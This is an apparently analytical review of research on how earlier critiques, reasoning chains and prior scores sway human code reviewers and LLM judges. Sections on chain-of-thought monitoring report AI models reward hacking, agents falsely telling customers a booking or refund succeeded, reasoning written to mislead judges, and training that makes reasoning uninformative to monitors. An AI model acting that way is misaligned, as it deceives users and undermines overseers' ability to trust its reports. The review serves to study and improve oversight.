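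ChatGPT's review also drew attention to less important issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and the other issues ChatGPT raised an average of 1.6. One comment called a method's logic sound but suggested documenting it better. Yet ChatGPT missed a bug that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

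The supplied reviews saved no time. Even developers given the complete and correct list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who wrote a review from scratch, though the increases in the table could be due to chance. Developers given a review still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

### One comment and a whole review

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether one comment from an earlier reviewer distracts the next reviewer. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw an existing comment that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

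The comment on the first change was about a method that fails if it receives a missing ("null") value. The comment on the second was about a logic error that appears only with unusual input.

| | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: other bug of the kind mentioned | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change: bug of another kind | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change: other bug of the kind mentioned | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
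| Second change: bug of another kind | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant, but it is very large. Programmers often rely on the rest of the program to ensure that a method never receives a missing value, and some of those who overlooked the bug said they don't generally check for this. The comment may therefore have changed developers' idea of what a reviewer should report, much as asking radiologists about neck arteries changed what they described. Spadini and colleagues did not report data on false alarms, so it is unclear whether the comment also led developers to object to harmless code.

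In both changes, developers who saw a comment did slightly worse on the bug of the other kind. Overall, 27 of 43 found it with a comment (63%) and 30 of 42 without one (71%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders rather than distractions, and they see no reason in their data to hide comments from later reviewers. The null-value result supports the claim that comments act as reminders for one neglected kind of bug, but the experiment is too small to show that comments do not distract.

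Spadini's results look more favourable to prior critiques than Tufano's, perhaps because Spadini's developers saw only one comment about one kind of bug, which left most of the review to them. They were also told to continue the review and find as many bugs as possible. In Tufano's study, ChatGPT's review typically listed about nine issues across a small program, so it looked finished, and developers may have treated their task as editing it. It is also easier to look elsewhere for the one kind of bug described in a single comment than for the many kinds in a long list of unrelated complaints. These explanations are plausible but untested. An experiment could give reviewers of the same program critiques of different lengths and compare how often they find the faults that every critique leaves out.

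### Critiques of critiques

If people struggle to judge an AI's answer, they may find it easier to judge a critique of that answer, or a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 university graduates, using exam questions that were hard for them. The participants first answered multiple-choice questions alone. Next they saw two AI answers with their reasoning, then also two AI critiques comparing those answers, and finally two critiques of the critiques. Qwen2.5 models of two sizes produced the answers and critiques. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly in three of the comparisons.

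| | Alone | With AI answers | Critiques added | Critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came when people first saw the AI's answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 points, and adding critiques of critiques lowered it slightly in all three comparisons.

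The small gains from critiques may come from seeing more AI answers rather than from the criticism itself. Each stage kept all the earlier AI output, and every critique ended with its own choice of answer. A person who received two critiques therefore had four AI answers to compare instead of two, and could have done better by counting them. To isolate the effect of reading critiques, the experiment would need a group that saw four AI answers and no critiques. At the last stage of the English test, people were right 64.1% of the time and the AI's critiques of critiques were right 64.8% of the time, so people would have done as well by copying the AI's conclusion as they did by judging it.

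### Critiques of scientific papers

Scientific peer review usually depends on several people judging a paper separately, so a shared critique could do more damage there. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, ran a trial with one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score, and four researchers each used it to rate the paper, giving it 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

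Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings near the borderline. It listed many strengths and weaknesses, which could easily suggest a middling score. But only two of the four researchers opened the paper, so the others had nothing else to base a rating on. The four were also different people from the original reviewers, and no comparison group rated the paper without the critique. The result suggests that a shared critique might reduce disagreement, but four people rating one paper is far too small a sample to establish that it does. If it does, an editor could mistake four opinions based on the same critique for four independent judgements.

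AI critiques of scientific papers contain useful information. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms that AI and the journals' reviewers had made of 82 papers. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for its worst. An AI critique with five points would therefore contain slightly less than one mistaken point on average. Correct AI criticisms were more often important than correct criticisms from the best human reviewer.

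About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct, so an editor or reviewer could learn something from them. However, pairs of AI reviewers raised the same criticism about six times as often as pairs of human reviewers, so three AI critiques are worth less than three independent human ones, even if each is individually as good. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the critiques but did not test what human reviewers do after reading them. Reviewers could gain from the new criticisms if they checked every point, but they would miss anything the AI had left out if they merely edited its list.

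### AI comments in everyday code review

Developers outside the laboratory follow AI comments much less readily than Tufano's participants did. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports a similar gap even among valid comments. About 60% of the human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. AI comments attached to a specific piece of code led to changes more often than general ones, perhaps because developers could check them more easily.

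These adoption rates are not directly comparable with the 7.1 of 8.8 issues that developers kept in Tufano's study. Keeping a comment in a review takes almost no effort, while adopting a suggestion means changing the code. A developer may also ignore a comment without judging it. Zhong and colleagues found that 85% to 87% of conversations started by an AI ended after its first comment. Low adoption may mean that developers are rejecting invented faults or overlooking real ones.

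If human reviewers did follow AI comments, they might focus on the wrong problems. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI reviews with human ones. Security made up 2.0% of the themes in the AI reviews and 19.1% in the human reviews, and correctness also had a smaller share in the AI reviews. Best practices and standards made up 30.8% of the AI themes, more than four times their share in human reviews. These figures are shares, so an AI that writes many more comments could still raise a fair number of security problems. But a reviewer who worked through its comments would spend much more time on coding conventions than on vulnerabilities.

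Some reviewers now deliberately leave the details to AI. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. In one part of the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards broader concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees trusted AI to deal with low-level defects first. This division of labour is sensible if the AI finds those defects, but if it misses one, nobody else may be looking for it. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code.

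One reason may be that reviewers have to read the AI's output too. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the proposals, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. The slowdown disappeared when the tool's developers collapsed the proposals in the reviewers' view but still let them open each one.

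Human reviewers also seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand changed lines of human-reviewed code in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or AI tools may be correcting problems before a person sees the code. Longer changes with more routine code would also lower the rate. None of these field studies had a list of the bugs in the code, so they cannot show whether reviewers now catch a smaller share of them.

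## Model judges shown the author's reasoning

When one model judges another's answer, the developer has to decide whether to show the judge the chain of reasoning behind the answer. The chain could expose a mistake, but it usually ends with an argument for the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had model judges mark the same answers with and without the reasoning.

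### Ten judges, with and without the chain

In the main experiment, a small model called Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from each of four collections: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (facts that have to be combined), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and MATH500 (competition math problems). Ten models (six for MATH500) then judged each answer twice, once with Qwen3-8B's reasoning and once without it. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without reasoning first.

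Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. Its reasoning includes 1957 as a date some sources might give, but rules it out because 1958 is "commonly accepted". A judge that reads this reasoning gets both a clue to the right answer and an argument against it.

Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were right. Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers as percentages of all 500 answers, which obscures the judges' error rates on wrong and right answers separately. The catch rates, false-alarm rates and d′ values below are not in the paper. They were calculated by dividing the wrongly accepted answers by the 76.8% that were wrong and the wrongly rejected answers by the 23.2% that were right, with "uncertain" counted as a flag. Each cell gives the result without the chain, then with it.

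| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2%, 33.2% | 50%, 14% | 16%, 4% | 1.02, 0.65 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 79.4%, 52.8% | 81%, 43% | 25%, 15% | 1.54, 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0%, 74.0% | 70%, 71% | 11%, 17% | 1.73, 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4%, 76.2% | 55%, 77% | 9%, 25% | 1.49, 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8%, 84.0% | 71%, 92% | 9%, 44% | 1.88, 1.59 |

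When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it caught 193 of the 384 wrong ones without the reasoning chain and only 55 with it. Seeing the chain made all seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak more willing to accept answers, while the three strong judges, at the bottom of the table, became less willing. Claude, one of the strong judges, caught 355 wrong answers with the chain, up from 274 without it, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 right ones, up from 11.

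Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the chain as evidence, because DeepSeek and Claude judged answers correctly more often when they saw it. But d′ fell for all ten judges, including these two. Most of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, and the results are not independent because all the judges read the same answers. The calculation also depends on the usual assumptions behind d′. Still, there is no sign that the chain helped any judge tell right answers from wrong ones on Natural Questions. It mainly moved the judges' thresholds, lowering them for strong judges and raising them for weak ones.

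### How agreement can rise while discrimination falls

Claude's false-alarm rate rose by about 34 percentage points and its catch rate by only 21. Its agreement with the truth still rose by 8.2 points, because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. It caught 81 more wrong answers and rejected 40 more right ones, a net gain of 41 correct judgements out of 500. If half of the answers had been right, the same rates would have lowered its agreement from 81% to 74%. At these rates, the change improves agreement only if more than about 62% of the answers are wrong.

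Because 76.8% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right slightly more often than Claude was without the chain. Making Claude stricter could have helped as much as showing it the chain. With its original d′, a threshold that produced 44% false alarms would have caught about 96% of the wrong answers.

A developer who can tolerate losing right answers may still prefer a stricter judge. Showing Claude the chain raised the share of right answers among those it accepted from 49% to 69%. For Qwen3-8B, that share fell from 34% to 25%, barely above the 23% it would have achieved by accepting everything.

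Perhaps Claude became stricter because the chains contained doubts that were missing from the short answers. The instructions asked whether the judge was sure, so a chain full of "maybe" and "let me make sure" could reasonably lead it to answer "uncertain". Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Claude's gain also did not appear when it judged answers from the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Even without the chain, it rejected 64% and 71% of their right answers. Adding the chain left its agreement unchanged at 77.2% for Qwen3-14B and lowered it from 73.0% to 70.4% for Qwen3-32B.

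On HotpotQA, the extra strictness lowered DeepSeek's agreement with the ground truth from 78.6% to 76.8%. Seeing the chain of thought raised the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers it caught from 84% to 93%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 38% to 68%.

### Mathematics and the appearance of skill

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B caught 18 of the 30 wrong answers without the chain and only four with it. Its agreement with the truth still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, and by that measure the chain seems to help weak judges most on this dataset. Agreement rose because Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer when it saw the chain, and 94.0% of the answers were right. A judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well.

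The chain may still have helped Qwen3-8B, because its false alarms fell from 112 of the 470 right answers to one. Its d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.7, although the 1.7 depends on just five rejections. A judge that cannot do its own working may recognise a correct calculation that is written out. A developer who uses the judge to find errors would still be worse off with the chain, because the judge would miss 26 of the 30 errors.

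Tu and colleagues also made a balanced set from MATH500, with 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so that a judge that accepted every answer would score only 50%. Showing the chain lowered agreement for five of the six judges. Qwen3-8B fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 56.4%, and GPT-4o from 95.7% to 90.0%. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 52.9% to 63.6%, mostly because it rejected fewer right answers.

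### Reasoning from a stronger author

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, the strong judges caught far fewer errors if they saw its reasoning. DeepSeek got 46.4% of Natural Questions right. Claude judged 90.0% of DeepSeek's answers correctly without the reasoning, but only 55.8% with it. Claude's catch rate dropped from 88% to 37% and its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 22%, so d′ fell from 2.6 to 0.4. A shift in threshold cannot explain this, because Claude became worse at recognising both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's catch rate fell even further, from 83% to 13%.

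When GPT-4o saw only the answers, it caught a larger share of DeepSeek's mistakes than of Qwen3-8B's. DeepSeek's mistakes therefore do not seem to have been unusually hard to spot, and its reasoning seems to have made them harder to catch. Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong, but they did not directly compare the quality of the models' reasoning.

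In another of their experiments, on a different sample of Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B judged answers from three authors of increasing size. The chain again lowered its catch rate, from 58% to 51% when the author was Qwen3-8B, from 58% to 43% when it was Qwen3-14B, and from 55% to 27% when it was Qwen3-32B. The drop was larger for stronger authors. For Qwen3-8B's own answers, the drop was far smaller than the fall from 50% to 14% in the main experiment, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample.

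The judges do not appear to favour their own work. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged each one immediately after writing it, and 61.7% when it received the answers and reasoning as a separate judge.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict also often miss a strong author's mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both authors and judges of full solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weaker authors often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger authors tended to make a mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last will find nothing wrong with such a solution.

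Using a stronger judge helps only to a limited extent. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, especially on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematical problems, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct solutions accepted levelled off at about 65%. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when the author was strong, because both judges missed most of the errors. The judges always saw the full solution, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better with only the answer.

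### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out what makes a reasoning chain convincing, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made some of the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the percentage of answers that four judges accepted, from a set in which 44.8% were correct.

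| Judge | Original chain | True sentences at the end | True sentences at the start | One sentence false, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 86.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 39.2 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Interrupting the chain, especially at the start, made judges much more suspicious. Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency is a key reason judges accept wrong answers. The results fit that conclusion, but the inserted sentences also made the chain irrelevant in places and plainly odd. Judges might have rejected the answers because the text looked corrupted, in which case the results would be little evidence of how judges respond to ordinary differences in fluency.

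The judges became more suspicious, but their judgement did not improve. The inserted sentences had no bearing on whether the answer was right. With true sentences at the start, DeepSeek accepted only 1.0% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the right ones. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them. Tu and colleagues report only how many answers the judges accepted, so the judges' catch rates in this test are unknown.

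Making one sentence false lowered acceptance by a further two points for Qwen3-8B and five for GPT-4o, far less than the interruption itself. Making more sentences false had no consistent effect; GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell to 7.8% in one version and rose to 23.4% in another. These tests are weak evidence about whether judges check facts, because the false statements were about the Earth's orbit or the boiling and freezing of water. The errors in a mistaken reasoning chain about Toyota's history are about Toyota, and a judge can detect them only with knowledge of that history.

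### Judging the reasoning itself

A judge has to read the reasoning when the developer wants to know whether it is sound. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on this task by planting faults in chains of reasoning and measuring how often they flagged faulty and correct steps. It reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of faulty steps but also flagged 29.6% of correct ones, while GPT-4.1 detected 82.7% and flagged 11.4%. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 2.15, so DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged more steps but was no better at telling faulty steps from correct ones. o4-mini did better, detecting 92.0% of faulty steps and flagging 10.4% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7.

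False alarms were much more common when the judges had to find the faulty step in a whole chain. The three judges detected 88% to 94% of the faulty chains but claimed to find an error in 40% to 55% of the error-free ones. A long chain gives a judge more chances to object mistakenly, and being asked to locate an error may encourage it to name one. Claude may have rejected right answers on Natural Questions for a similar reason, because reading more text gave it more to doubt.

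A checklist gives the judge something other than the author's account to rely on. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned Korean court judgments into lists of the issues in each case and the court's conclusion on each. Model judges used the lists to mark whether a model's legal reasoning had covered each issue and reached the right conclusion. Two groups of lawyers who did the same task had an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models from OpenAI and Google scored 0.62 to 0.74 for agreement with the lawyers, while the small Gemma-3-4B scored 0.20.

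Gemini 2.0 Flash was still lenient when given the court's conclusion. Lee and colleagues compared its judgments with the lawyers' issue by issue and found that it gave too much credit for both coverage and correctness, and rarely too little. It often treated a legal concept in the reasoning as the one on the checklist when the two were only similar. The comparison covered only 44 cases, so it shows the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

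### Reasoning as evidence of misbehaviour

Showing evaluators the author's reasoning has worked much better when they are looking for misconduct. An evaluator with this job, which developers call a monitor, might have to decide whether a model solved a programming task honestly or exploited a flaw in the tests (reward hacking). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that saw a model's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. The monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better in almost all of the settings, which came from 13 evaluations.

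More suspicion alone would not produce this result, because OpenAI's scoring also penalizes monitors for flagging sound items. In evaluations where the monitor predicts a property of the output, such as reward hacking, OpenAI multiplies the catch rate by the share of sound items left unflagged. This product is the square of the g-mean, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines as the geometric mean of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. On this measure, Claude's score on Natural Questions would fall from 0.65 without the chain to 0.52 with it, even though its agreement with the truth rose.

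Reasoning can help a monitor because it may reveal intentions that the output hides. A program that cheats to pass its tests can look much like one that passes them legitimately, but the model may have written in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that misbehave often state what they are doing in their reasoning. In fact-checking, the author usually isn't hiding an intention. Qwen3-8B's reasoning about Toyota shows that it believed 1958 was the better answer, and most of the reasoning argues for that answer, but a judge needs to know whether it is true.

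OpenAI attributes this openness to training, which rewards a reasoning model mainly for its final answer. This gives the model little incentive to hide a plan in its reasoning and a good incentive to write down thoughts that help it succeed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* indicates that models also have difficulty controlling what they write there. In another test, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors improved more when they saw the reasoning behind the reply than when they saw only the reply. The models disclosed less in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

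Monitors also made better use of extra computing time when they could see the reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning contained information that a more careful reader could extract. However, monitors did very poorly on an evaluation of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its judgement to please the user. OpenAI warns that its tests may not closely resemble actual misconduct.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later corrected a flaw in tests where researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Random variation could make a change seem influential when it had no effect, and the monitor was then marked wrong for not detecting an influence. The corrected method uses one part of the data to select cases with a real effect and another to score the monitor. It showed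 that an apparent decline in monitorability during one training run was unreliable. OpenAI already uses monitors of this kind on its internal agents.

A monitor needs the model's reasoning to include the relevant facts, but not every step. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. If the model leaves out its intention, the monitor can't fill it in as easily, because it has no other way to know what the model was trying to do.

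Seeing the author's reasoning also helps little if that reasoning wrongly concludes that the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI agents that told customers they had changed a booking or issued a refund when the database showed otherwise. Such false claims made up 79% of the failures of one reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Its reasoning typically explained why the action should have worked without checking whether it had, so a monitor looking for deceit would not find it there.

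Advani then asked five judges to separate these false successes from real ones. Removing the agent's closing message raised the ROC area of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.576 to 0.640. The test used only about 200 conversations, so the improvement could be due to chance, and one of the five judges did slightly worse without the message. Even with the message removed, all five judges were poor at working out from the rest of the record whether the booking had changed. A simple classifier trained on word patterns in the closing messages reached about 0.83, so the conversations contained usable clues.

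*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that reasoning written to persuade can mislead judges. Training can also make reasoning uninformative without anyone intending it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with flawed rewards until the models exploited the flaws in at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of the other tasks. Some models still wrote reasoning that followed the instructions but output that did not, and others reduced their reasoning to short, empty phrases. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the squared g-mean by only about 0.1. The stronger monitor helped mainly on coding tasks where the reasoning contained a draft of the solution, which the monitor could check against the question.

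Developers may be able to reverse some of this loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models to include the information monitors need. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including some the researchers had trained to write shorter chains or to avoid being flagged by a monitor.

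## Model judges shown an earlier score

Unlike an author's reasoning, an earlier score is only a number and gives a judge no argument to check. A judge can be shown one unintentionally when a system has a model revise its work until the judge accepts it, because the score from one round can stay in the prompt for the next. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing such a score changes a judge's assessment of the same text.

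### Eight judges and a random score

GPT-5.2 wrote answers to 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked it for competent but unexceptional work and replaced answers that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight models then scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. In the second, the researchers also told it that the answer was a revision. In the third, they also gave it an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" that they had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Each judge scored every answer 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

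The table compares the full metadata with none.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
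| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of them gave only slightly lower ones. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. How much a drop in scores affects acceptance depends on how close the scores were to the pass mark. For example, a judge that drops from 5 to 4.4 still accepts the answer. This is why Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate fell almost three times as far as Llama-3.2-3B's, although their scores fell by similar amounts.

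The number of evaluations makes the results look more precise than they are. Repeating a judgement 100 times gives a good average for that text, but there were only 20 texts. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied so much from text to text.

Almost any disturbance would tend to lower scores near 5, because they have little room to rise. But scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and task where the usual score was between 3 and 4.5, so this limit cannot fully explain the drop. The judges had therefore become more likely to reject the answers. It is unknown whether they also became worse at telling good answers from bad ones, because each task had only one answer, of moderate to good quality.

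### The presence of a score and its size

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how seeing an earlier score affected GPT-4.1's rating of one creative-writing answer. The answer averaged 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, with practically no difference between earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. With anchoring in the usual sense, a 1.0 should lower the rating more than a 3.9. The researchers instead call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the metadata lowers the rating and the size of the earlier score adds little. Perhaps GPT-4.1 inferred only that an earlier version had failed, which would be equally true with either score.

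This pattern is not general, even for GPT-4.1. The researchers had chosen that task because it showed a strong effect. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models barely responded. On a summarising task about relativity, GPT-4.1 showed ordinary anchoring, with its score rising by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. If that relationship is linear, an earlier score of 3.9 lowered its judgement by about 0.05 points, while a score of 1.0 lowered it by about 0.8. The metadata also included an attempt number, so neither test isolates the effect of the earlier score.

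A verdict stated in words influences judges more when it sounds more certain. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a note attributed to an expert who had already reviewed the work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, yet a false note reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed attempt contained. The note's effect grew steadily as its wording went from "might" to "definitely". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length.

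In the experiment with random scores, judges' scores moved least for code review, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual questions. Kapetanovic and colleagues do not explain this, but code may be easier to check. Brown and colleagues suggest something similar, because false notes reversed fewer verdicts on programming tasks with tests that the judge could run, though they did not measure how checkable each task was. But the judges who saw random scores could not run anything, and scores for factual answers, which are also right or wrong, moved most. The effect also varied most across judges in code review, so the average may be small partly because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Five code tasks are too few to conclude that judges of code resist earlier verdicts in general. A low score for overall quality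 also differs from a "safe" label, which is a specific claim about the code.

### What random low scores can show

The experiment shows that the judgements were not independent, so a developer would be wrong to treat each round of scoring by most of these judges as a fresh opinion. It is less clear that the judges made a mistake, because the prompt presented the random number as a genuine score. Radiologists who were told that a random number was a colleague's estimate were in the same position.

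On the relativity task, GPT-4.1's average score was 4.25 on its own. When it was shown earlier scores averaging about 2.5, its average fell by 0.43, roughly a quarter of the gap. If the earlier scores had come from an equally good judge independently scoring the same text, the best estimate would be about halfway between the two, and GPT-4.1 would have moved too little. But the earlier scores were for a previous version, so they should count for less if revision usually improves the work. How much less depends on how good the revisions are, which the judge could not determine. The test therefore doesn't establish that real earlier scores make judgements worse.

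The earlier scores were also always below the pass mark, because the researchers had in mind a system in which accepted work does not return for another round. For error detection, a high score may be more dangerous, since it could persuade a judge to accept faulty work. Brown and colleagues tested false notes claiming failure and false notes claiming success. The notes claiming failure reversed more correct verdicts on four of the five sets of tasks, but the notes claiming success reversed more on the fifth, which consisted of repairs to real software.

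### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message "compliant", "drifting" or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly, and GPT-4.1 classified them again.

Without any metadata, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors (21.6%). When it saw Llama's wrong label, it corrected only 25 (11.3%). The paper reports this drop as the metadata blocking 48% of error corrections. For the messages that Llama had classified correctly, the researchers invented a wrong earlier label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without the label, and it switched to the invented one in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%). Its accuracy on this group fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

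These results are evidence of over-reliance, but every label GPT-4.1 saw was wrong. In practice it would have seen Llama's real labels, which were right half the time. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right about 215 of the 441 messages, four fewer than Llama. With Llama's real labels, it would have been right about roughly 25 of the messages Llama got wrong, so it would have needed 190 of the 219 Llama got right to match its total without labels. That is quite possible, because seeing Llama's wrong labels raised GPT-4.1's agreement with them by 16 percentage points, and a similar rise for the right labels would bring it to about 201 of the 219.

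Total accuracy could therefore stay the same or improve while GPT-4.1 became much less useful as a check on Llama. GPT-4.1 disagreed with 34% of Llama's wrong labels when it could not see them and 18% when it could. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4.1 also got worse at telling Llama's right labels from its wrong ones, because it never saw the right ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

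Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two prompts for the judge, GPT-4.1, on the relativity task. One required it to assess each criterion separately before scoring. The other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Difference | Change per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
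| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the difference and made GPT-4.1's scores follow the size of the earlier score more closely. With the warning, its scores no longer followed that size, but they still fell by about as much as before.

The warning looks more useful if the aim is to match the score an ordinary judge would have given without the metadata, which was 4.25. The warned judge gave 4.04, which is closer to that score than the unwarned judge's 3.82 and just above the pass mark. However, the warning achieved this partly by making GPT-4.1 more lenient in general, since it raised scores even without metadata. These figures all come from a single text.

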